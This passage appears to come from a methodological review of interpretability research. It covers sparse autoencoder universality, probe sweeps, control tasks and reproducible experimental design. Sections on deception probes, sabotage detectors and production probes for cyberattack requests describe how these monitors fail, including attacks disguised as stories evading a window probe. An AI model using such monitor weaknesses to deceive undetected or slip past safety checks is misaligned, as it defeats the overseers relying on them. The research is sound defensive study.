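Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent whose values had the highest correlation with its own. They repeated the comparison with a Pythia model trained from another seed in place of Mamba, and again with new SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

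| Compared with the original Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Single neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity. For SAE latents, changing only the SAE seed accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Retraining the model lowers the average correlation by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. The 0.02 may be too low, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12. Each Pythia latent therefore had twice as many possible matches in Mamba, and the best match tends to score higher when there are more candidates.

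The best matches, with correlations near 1, were typically latents that responded to a single token, such as a word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. Latents for more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 were usually uninterpretable. The evidence of recurrence is therefore weaker for complex latents, which are often the ones that interest researchers most, than for single-token latents.

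Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the weaker claim that latents have a similar geometric arrangement in two models even if their directions differ. They paired latents by how well their activity correlated and compared the arrangements in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds weighted combinations of the entries in each model's directions that correlate most strongly across the pairs, then averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether the distances between latents in one model are ranked similarly to the distances between their partners in the other.

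Dictionaries from middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when latents were paired at random. Their RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. SVCCA ignores any stretching of the space, while RSA depends on distances, so the two dictionaries have broadly similar layouts but differ in most details.

These scores cover only 10 to 30% of the latent pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Among the remaining pairs, groups of latents for one topic were often similar too. In the two small Pythia models, 24 latents related to emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for random pairings of the same latents. But in a comparison of two Gemma models, the similarity between latents for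 countries was not statistically significant.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains one dictionary for several models. Adapters translate the activations of four language models into a common space, where a single TopK SAE with k = 32 describes all of them. When two models read the same text, the overlap between their sets of active latents (shared latents divided by all latents active in either) was about 0.6, so they shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. The overlap was as high for a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. This shows that one set of latents can describe several models once their activations have been translated, but it doesn't show that separately trained dictionaries would find the same set.

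Evidence that effects recur across models is more limited. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), researchers took directions that make one model answer in a given language and transferred them to another model. They worked well for some languages but not others, and tended to work better for more common ones. Transferring directions for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

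Model parts can also have the same function without being in the same place. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds per size. These heads emerged after about 2 billion training tokens in nearly every case, but their positions in the network varied much more. Looking for the same head in the same layer would have missed much of this regularity.

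### Does agreement come from the model or from how researchers trained and compared the dictionaries?

The four claims have different support, and each has its own weak point.

| What recurs | Main evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Most GPT-2 latents across seeds; many latents across widths | The 0.7 threshold is too loose to imply the same effect |
| Firing pattern | Average correlations of 0.74 to 0.81 across SAEs and models | Strongest for single tokens |
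| Effect | Up to 70% of matched pairs in vision encoders; some steering directions between language models | Few studies; large differences between settings |
| Subspace | Unstable latents in GPT-2; similar layouts for selected latents in two models | Says little about individual latents |

The evidence on subspaces from GPT-2 includes a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions alone. It worked almost as well on another run's dictionary as on the one it was trained on. But latents that share a region don't necessarily have the same effects. In the vision encoders, even a fitted combination of all the latents in the other SAE reproduced the effect of at most 11 poorly matched latents in any setting.

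Dictionaries can also agree because of the training objective. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same directions, apart from their order, if the runs share an objective, their training losses approach the same long-run average, and training finds the best solution, which must be unique. These conditions don't require the solution to consist of the model's own features, so the runs could also agree on merged features.

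Shared text could also explain some of the matches. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and use the same tokenizer. Lan and colleagues also compared only models that share a tokenizer. Single-token latents will be active on the same tokens in any two models that represent the current word, including random models like those Heap and colleagues studied. Two random models might therefore have many latents with correlations near 1, even though neither has learned anything. Lan and colleagues' main baseline, random pairing, does not rule out this explanation.

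Comparisons with random models can help show how much of the similarity between features comes from the training text. The stability of directions in GPT-2 fell sharply when the weights were random. Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomised Pythia-70M, but in the experiments with SAEs they trained themselves, only 2 to 4% of feature pairs survived their filters, which leaves little to compare. Repeating the Pythia and Mamba correlation study on random models and on models trained on different text would show how much of the 0.74 correlation comes from the text.

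The test on vision encoders is the strictest of these comparisons, but it cannot identify the model's own features either. Two latents pass if they add the same vectors to the same tokens, whether or not the encoder uses those vectors as units. For example, if every run merged the same two real features into a "red triangle" latent, that latent would pass every time.

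## What do sweeps of probes show?

Probes use labeled data, so researchers can check a probe's answers directly. With dictionaries, they have to rely on a proxy because nobody can list the true features. Chance, selection and the choice of data can still mislead researchers in sweeps of either tool.

A sweep of probes can vary the type of classifier and the number of training examples, as well as the layer, token position, training data and weight penalty. When a probe reads many tokens, researchers must also choose a pooling rule, such as averaging the tokens or taking the highest score.

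### Picking the best layer

Suppose a researcher probes 12 layers and the true accuracy is 0.80 at every one. With 200 test examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028. If the 12 errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy will on average be 1.63 standard errors above the true value, or about 0.846. Chance alone produces this gain of nearly five points and determines which layer scores highest.

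The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and score it on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) did this with 12 layers per model and compared the result with the peak accuracy. The peak overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This is less than in the example, perhaps because probes on different layers tend to fail on the same examples.

Probe sweeps on small datasets need more care. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 100 examples and activations with 8,192 entries, so a probe could fit any labels perfectly. The researchers chose the regularization penalty by cross-validation within the training data, scored the probe on held-out examples, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. The accuracy with the real labels had to beat the accuracies with shuffled labels. Each layer is tested separately,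 so a significant result at the best layer still needs a correction for the number of layers tried.

Separate validation data help only if they resemble the data the probe will be used on. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the AUROC of probes for medical questions differed between writing styles by 0.080 when the researchers chose each model's layer using all four styles, and by 0.160 when they used only textbook prose. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the researchers used the usual validation procedure and chose layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes, which then performed weakly or near chance on most tests.

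Researchers can also avoid choosing a single layer by using several. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses an ensemble of linear probes to detect sabotage and deception, covering six layers at fixed depths from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrated this with part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, an early language model. Its control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

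| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy mainly reflects its own capacity and is weak evidence about how much grammar ELMo encodes. Hewitt and Liang also swept four ways of restraining a probe other than limiting its size. Dropout, the most popular at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity, but weight decay and smaller training sets could.

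In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

This result also shows a weakness of control tasks, which is that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same kind of probe learned random tags better on one layer than on another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a probe that had looked highly selective on other tests reached 74% on random tags. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations.

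Newer control tasks test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

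### Do SAEs add anything to a set of ordinary probes?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They probed the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They tried ten settings of each of five ordinary methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries.

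Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much SAE probes improve on ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, once from the ordinary methods alone and once with SAE probes added, and compared the test scores of the two choices. Training many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would make SAEs look good through selection alone.

Adding SAE probes to the methods a researcher chooses from can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and gets 0.87 on test data instead of 0.89.

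| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of training labels flipped | SAE probe worse on average |
| Covariate shift | Altered test texts for eight tasks | SAE probe often worse |

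Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one case of covariate shift, a latent for the phrase "living room" detected it almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French test texts because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all.

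The design favours ordinary probes in some ways and SAE probes in others. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there, and they offered several SAE probes at once, which raises the chance that one is selected because it did well on validation data by luck. But they also used test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of latents, which favours SAE probes. SAE probes still did worse in a direct comparison without the selection step, and they showed no advantage on Llama-3.1-8B either.

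A weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. An earlier study of a single dataset found that SAE probes did slightly better when they used each latent's highest value over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this pooling, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of their tasks, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let the baselines learn which tokens matter.

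Probes did better on dictionaries with a higher L0, while dictionary width hardly mattered. Newer dictionary architectures scored slightly higher than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Why these tasks make a quiet benchmark

The 113 tasks later became sae-probes, the most reliable of the SAEBench scores that Chanin audited. Chanin offers two explanations for its reliability, more datasets and cross-validated penalties. If noise were independent across datasets, averaging over 113 instead of five would divide it by √(113/5), or about 4.8. The measured noise fell about ninefold for probes on one latent but only from 0.003 to 0.002 for probes on five latents, so the number of datasets cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody has tested the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

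### Which choices matter for detecting deception?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. For each probe, they presented the same factual statements as the model's own words under two system prompts, one telling it to be honest and one telling it to deceive. The probe learned to distinguish the two conditions. The researchers varied the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the tokens used and the layer, then estimated how much of the variance in AUROC came from each choice.

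| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The results from the two models agree, which makes a convincing case that the prompts matter, but the small share for layer depends on which layers were tested. On Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42. Including early layers, where probes are often weak, would probably have raised that share. The share for prompts may also depend on which ones were tested, since some of their prompt pairs were controls that describe harmless behaviour such as joking. If the sweep included these, they would have widened the spread of results.

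Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive answers. A standard pair of prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. The best single probe, chosen on validation data, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes separately for each dataset gave 0.797.

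The 0.797 figure has the same bias as picking a layer on test data. To check how much of the gain was luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Much of the advantage is therefore real, although someone who has to choose a probe in advance would probably score somewhat below 0.797.

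For nine of the ten test datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the honest examples from the deceptive ones. But each probe can also use accidental differences between the two groups in its dataset, so these scores may not measure how well anyone could detect deception in general.

### Probes for a deployed model

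Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, among other distribution shifts. The weighted error in the table covers all their test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

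| Probe | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Sum of 20 highest-token scores | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Highest ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens can far outnumber the harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score avoids this, but among a million harmless tokens a few are likely to score high by chance. The window probe takes a weighted average of each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence. Training on long prompts worked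 slightly better but took 22 times as much compute.

Pooling was decisive in this sweep, but the choice of tokens explained less than 1% of the variance in the deception sweep. These results are compatible because the training statements in the deception sweep were single sentences, so the options differed by only a few tokens.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. They report that the gap between the linear probe (0.064) and the best design (0.025) was over 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. The median gain was 0.003, but the mean was 0.008, and the gap is about five times the mean. The best seed on the test data was also often much better than the one they had chosen, so results vary more between seeds than these gains suggest. The differences among the three best designs were not statistically significant.

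No probe design handled every distribution shift. The window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

### Accurate probes with unreliable directions

A probe's accuracy usually varies little with the seed when the training and test data come from the same dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where the seed changes the split between training and test data, the standard deviation of AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. But when researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the standard deviation reached about 0.20 for some models, so a transfer score from a single seed is almost uninformative for those models.

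Small test sets also make accuracy less stable. For one model in *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), three seeds gave accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. All the accuracies in that comparison are multiples of 1/48, which suggests the test set had 48 examples. One changed answer would then move accuracy by about two percentage points.

A probe's direction can vary much more than its accuracy. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) points out that with 64 training examples and 2,048 entries per activation, a probe can classify well while its direction is mostly noise.

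An invented example with these sizes shows why. Suppose each class has 32 examples, the activations vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 1 in every entry, and the true averages are 8 apart. The probe's direction is the difference between the two sample averages. Each entry of that difference has an error variance of 1/32 + 1/32 = 1/16, which adds up to 128 over all entries, compared with a squared signal of 8² = 64. The cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the true one is therefore about

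√(64 / (64 + 128)) = 0.58

Along this direction, the class averages are 8 × 0.58 = 4.6 standard deviations apart, enough to classify about 99% of new examples correctly. A probe trained on 64 fresh examples would be just as accurate, but the similarity between its direction and the first probe's would be 64/192 = 0.33. The two would not count as the same feature by the 0.7 threshold usually used for dictionaries.

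The moral-knowledge study tests whether a probe's direction is stable by resampling its 32 training pairs with replacement and retraining the probe 200 times. It counts the direction as stable if the retrained directions have an average similarity to the original above 0.8. This is a lenient test because every new sample reuses the same pairs. In the invented example, it would give a similarity of about 0.78, while an independent sample would give 0.33.

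Probe directions can be very stable when the data stay the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared directions at successive training stages of the Olmo models. The directions from three stages after pretraining had similarities of at least 0.998 to each other. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. These figures don't measure how much the direction would change with another sample of prompts.

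### A good score for the wrong concept

When two concepts often occur together in training data, a probe for one may learn the other. Suppose half the sentences in a dataset are positive, half are about science, and the two labels have a correlation of ρ. The labels then agree on (1 + ρ)/2 of the sentences. At ρ = 0.9, a "positive sentiment" probe that detects only science is right 95% of the time on data with the same correlation, but only half the time on data where the labels are uncorrelated.

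Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured when this happens. They generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training data, but tested on sentences in which the concepts were unrelated. They scored each probe by the correlation between its output and the true label.

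On Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on uncorrelated data were almost perfectly accurate on their own concept and at chance on the others. When the concepts were correlated in the training data, probe scores held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and dropped sharply at correlations of 0.9 and above. Scores dropped just as sharply when Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead.

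This is fairly reassuring about moderate correlations, since a few examples that separate the concepts can be enough for a probe to tell them apart. But the training set had over 380,000 artificial sentences. Real datasets are often much smaller and can contain many accidental correlations at once. In one of the 113 tasks, distinguishing human from AI-written text, the AI texts ended with a period more often, and a latent that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82.

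A probe may learn something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself, and a test set in which the two also occur together cannot reveal the error. Natarajan and colleagues found that their standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which suggests that it had learned something broader than deception. Researchers can look for such errors by testing on examples where only the concept or only a likely substitute is present.

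### Information that the model may not use

Even a probe that isolates its concept shows only that the information is present. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers added a vector to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model and asked the model to locate it. At one setting, a probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 12.0%, so the real probe had not just learned to guess. The activations contained information that the model mostly failed to use in its answer.

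The size of that gap depends on the settings. When the researchers chose where to add the vector and how strongly to suit the model's own answers, those answers were right 89.6% of the time. They acknowledge that they chose the setting with the large gap after seeing the sweep. The comparison shows that a probe can be far more accurate than the model's answers, but not how often this happens.

To learn whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output, as they do for dictionaries. Mueller and colleagues ran such tests only on SAE latents. Steering with a latent often changed several concepts, even when the latent had responded to only one. No one has tested whether probe directions trained on the same sentences would be more selective, though the linear probes in AxBench detected concepts well and steered poorly.

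## How should a sweep be designed and reported so that others can reproduce it?

A result can reproduce in several senses. Rerunning the same code on the same dictionaries shows whether the reported numbers are right, but the numbers can match exactly even if the best design won only because of a lucky seed. Training the dictionaries again from new seeds tests for that luck. Looking for the effect in another model or dataset shows how widely it holds.

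### Rerunning, repeating and extending a study

Before auditing SAEBench, Chanin scored a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16k latents and compared the results with the scores Karvonen and colleagues had published for it. Eight of the nine scores matched to within 0.012, and the ninth, SCR with 500 latents, was 0.302 against a published 0.344. Chanin describes all the differences as well within the standard deviation of repeated evaluations, but three of them exceed one standard deviation. Noise alone can produce a gap of about three standard deviations when the mean of five evaluations is compared with a single published score, so none of the differences is good evidence of an error in the code.

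RAVEL was not among the nine scores. Its code crashed under a newer version of a standard software library, and Chanin had to patch it. Anyone who publishes a sweep should therefore record the software versions as well as the settings.

Even the same code, settings and seed can give different results on different hardware. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied causal interventions, in which researchers replace part of a model's activations and observe its answer. They gave language models hidden pathways that stay inactive on the test prompts, then checked whether various detectors could identify the interventions that produced the expected answer only through one of these pathways.

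When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on another GPU, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.51, which is chance level, and the two best detectors fell from 0.86 to about 0.75. They attribute the drops to a matrix decomposition and the training of some interventions, both of which gave different results on the new GPU. The cases to be detected also changed. On the first GPU, 246 of 1,024 successful interventions depended on a planted pathway, compared with 66 of 853 on the second. Scores for a related task that covered all interventions, successful or not, changed by at most 0.05.

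The 0.21 figure comes from a single configuration, so it isn't an estimate of the typical hardware effect. But it is a reason to publish the trained objects as well as the code, so that others can score the same objects. Liu and Chen report averages over many configurations rather than individual results, and they save each configuration's software versions and file hashes (short codes that show whether a file has changed).

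Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane. They measured how well latents picked out each cluster, either alone or in groups whose members all had to be active. They trained every setting from ten seeds, and their main figures show the best run. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best ReLU run had an F1 of 0.405 with one latent and 0.887 with seven.

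They chose the best seed because their theorems concern what latents can represent, and one successful dictionary can show that a representation is possible. Someone training a dictionary needs to know what a typical run achieves, and the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better. An appendix gives the means and standard deviations over the ten seeds. The seed affected the scores substantially, even with a single latent, but the trends stayed the same.

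In one of the synthetic tests, Chanin looked for an effect in other data. In the standard synthetic world, sparse-probing scores for rare features were weakly correlated with dictionary quality (0.23), as they should be. The correlation was 0.13 in a world where features were active half as often, 0.73 where they were active more often, and 0.67 where their strengths varied more. Chanin's explanation is that common features can reveal the presence of rare ones once the rare ones occur often enough.

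Each of the three variants had only nine SAEs, including three damaged ones and the perfect oracle, and such extreme cases can inflate a correlation. These cases cannot explain the whole rise, because the variant with the low correlation had the same mix of SAEs.

### What twelve training runs can show

Suppose a researcher has 36 hours on an H100 GPU, about the time Chanin took to train the panel of 12 Matryoshka SAEs at roughly three hours per run of 300 million tokens. If a score has standard deviation s between training seeds of one design, the difference between the averages of two sets of n runs has a standard error of s√(2/n).

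| Use of the 12 runs | Runs compared | Standard error | Repeats to estimate s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate settings, one seed each | 1 against 1 | 1.41 s | No |
| 4 separate settings, three seeds each | 3 against 3 | 0.82 s | Yes |
| 2 × 2 factorial, three seeds each | 6 against 6 | 0.58 s | Yes |

Running twelve settings with one seed each explores the most settings, but the researcher cannot tell a good setting from a lucky seed. Running four settings with three seeds each gives a usable estimate of s, the pooled standard deviation across seeds within a setting, with eight degrees of freedom.

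The factorial design uses the same number of runs more efficiently. Its four settings combine two choices, such as architecture (BatchTopK or Matryoshka) and k (50 or 100). The researcher compares the six Matryoshka runs with the six BatchTopK runs, and the six runs at k = 50 with the six at k = 100. Every run counts in both comparisons, so the smallest reliable difference falls from 1.88 s to 1.33 s. Changing one choice at a time would take 18 runs to reach the same standard error, with six for a default design and six for each change. Chanin's four very different SAEs form this grid, but with one seed each.

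With more choices to test, a researcher can train 12 different settings once each and still compare six runs with six for each choice. The Plackett–Burman design, a standard plan for this, handles up to 11 two-level choices. A researcher who tests only five can use the other six comparisons to estimate the noise, as long as the choices do not interact.

### When interactions spoil the gain

Suppose Matryoshka SAEs score 0.04 higher than BatchTopK SAEs at k = 50 and no higher at k = 100. Comparing all six runs of each architecture gives an average advantage of 0.02, which is wrong at both values of k. The researcher has to compare the architectures separately at each k, with three runs against three, which raises the standard error back to 0.82 s.

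Detecting the interaction is harder. It is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is 0.82 s × √2 = 1.15 s, and only an interaction larger than about 2.7 s could be detected reliably. Finding no interaction is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. In a Plackett–Burman design, an interaction between two choices also distorts the estimated effects of all the other choices.

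Interactions between hyperparameters are common in SAE sweeps. In SAEBench, for example, the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared above an L0 of 200. Sweeps should therefore vary architecture, width and L0 together in a full factorial design, with enough runs to examine each combination. Designs with fewer runs suit choices that probably don't interact.

### Scoring can take more compute than training

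The 36 hours cover training only. Chanin trained 16 SAEs for the two panels in about 84 H100-hours, but scoring their 244 checkpoints took another 500 to 650, or at least two hours per checkpoint. At that rate, scoring only the final checkpoint of 12 SAEs would take about 25 to 32 hours, nearly as long as training them.

The choice of scores therefore affects how many dictionaries a researcher has time to train. Once the model's activations are stored, reconstruction scores and sae-probes take 5 to 15 minutes, while SCR and TPP each take 20 to 40 minutes per dictionary. Leaving out SCR and TPP, which Chanin advises against using, saves 8 to 16 hours on 12 dictionaries, enough to train about three to five more.

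### Fixing comparisons in advance

A sweep offers many possible comparisons, and a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the scores will tend to pick those that chance has favoured. Li limited this risk in the study of matching latents in vision encoders. Li used one setting to develop the test. Before measuring the other three, Li fixed the tolerance, two of the controls, a rule for predicting passes from cosine similarities, and three comparisons. Each comparison required one share to exceed a baseline share q by a set margin:

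required margin = min(0.1, (1 − q) / 2)

The margin is 0.1 when the baseline is 0, but only 0.01 when the baseline is 0.98, because little room remains above it.

The three comparisons turned out very differently:

- Matched latents passed more often than the controls by the required margin in every setting, though only narrowly at layer 6 of DINOv2 (0.119 against 0).
- Li expected the full test to agree with itself on two halves of the images clearly more often than the cosine rule agreed with it. In one setting the gap exceeded the margin by a single pair in 2,560, and in the other two it fell short. On new images it fell short in all three.
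- Li also planned to check whether matching latents kept the same name in another run, but the available object labels named too few latents to answer the question.

Without the advance plan, readers would probably have seen only the success. Li marks every later analysis with a dagger, including the test at the edited layer, which takes less compute, so readers know it needed confirmation on new data. Researchers can therefore fix some comparisons in advance and still explore others. A public, dated copy of the plan also lets readers check the order of events.

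### What to match, control and release

Researchers should compare architectures at equal measured L0, since L0 affects most scores. Zhang and colleagues trained more TopK SAEs with k in the hundreds and thousands because some of their ReLU SAEs had L0 values that high. They also found that trends in ReLU SAEs shifted with width, and suggested looking at the share of latents active (L0 divided by width) alongside L0.

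Random controls show what score a method gets when there is nothing to find, but they also need to be comparable to the trained models. On the half-width DINOv2 SAEs, Li's control dictionaries with random decoders had 389 latents active per token, compared with 76 in the trained ones. This difference could partly explain why the controls failed to match any latent. A control that shuffles the matches among trained latents avoids the problem.

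A study also needs a control that should succeed. Li made copies of each SAE with the latents reordered and rescaled so that every latent still added exactly the same vectors, and all 640 pairs passed. Liu and Chen found almost no sign that ordinary interventions in unmodified models worked through unnatural activity, and they used planted pathways as a control to interpret this negative result. The same measure detected 80 to 94% of successes through planted pathways that drove single neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The negative result therefore rules out only the first kind of pathway.

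Error bars should reflect the source of random variation that matters for the claim. Li's intervals come from resampling the latents while keeping the trained SAEs fixed, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a new set of SAEs. Li also reports each SAE separately, and at layer 6 between 55 and 76 of 512 pairs passed (11 to 15%). When there are few seeds, showing every result this way is more informative than an error bar. A 95% interval for a design's average extends 2.5 standard deviations in each direction with three seeds, and 1.2 with five.

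Releasing every run, including the poor ones, lets others match runs differently, estimate the bias from picking the best run, or apply a new measure. For example, Zhang and colleagues reused 36 of the SAEBench dictionaries to study feature absorption. In TopK dictionaries with 65k latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, they found that other latents had absorbed the first-letter feature on 22 to 32% of tokens. The rate never exceeded 7.8% in ReLU dictionaries, although Karvonen and colleagues had ranked ReLU worst on absorption.

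Zhang and colleagues count a token as absorbed only if none of the letter's main latents is active, while the SAEBench score also counts partial shortfalls. In the sparsest ReLU dictionaries, the main latents covered the letters so poorly that Zhang and colleagues conclude there was no real letter latent to absorb. A low absorption rate can therefore mean that a dictionary never learned the general feature. The dictionaries are public, so anyone can apply both measures to them.

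Exploratory runs are harder to account for. Chanin released the code and the trained panels, but estimates that the whole project took two to three times the reported compute. The paper omits the extra experiments because they did not change the qualitative findings. Even a list of them would help readers judge how much selection took place.

### Resampling the data in circuit discovery

Researchers can measure some kinds of variation without training anything again. In circuit discovery, they look for a small set of connections (edges) inside a model that accounts for one behaviour. They estimate each edge's causal effect on many inputs, average the estimates, and keep the edges with the largest effects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, propose repeating the whole procedure on resampled data. They draw 100 new datasets from the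 original examples with replacement, find a circuit for each, and measure the overlap of every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 16 have a Jaccard index of 16/24 = 0.67. Across three language models and three simple tasks, the average index was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

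Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over inputs reduces the noise, but a small change in the data can still add edges near the cut-off to the circuit or remove them.

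Circuits were more similar across newly generated datasets (average index 0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). Méloux and colleagues suggest the mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, so the gap may partly reflect differences in how the researchers built the datasets. They also paraphrased the prompts for only two of the three tasks.

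The choice of method mattered even more. On one task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of the procedure found circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs. The scores alone would therefore not have shown that the circuits differed, and neither circuit explained the behaviour well.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap index and the variation in error over at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum index for calling a circuit stable. Small circuits have more trouble meeting a fixed threshold because each edge affects the index more. Replacing one edge out of 20 gives an index of 19/21 = 0.90, while replacing one out of six gives 5/7 = 0.71. Researchers should therefore also report the circuit's size, and perhaps how often each edge appears. A stable circuit can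 still be wrong, just as different dictionaries can contain the same merged features.

For SAEs, resampling the training data would mean training again each time, so the method is practical only for small ones.

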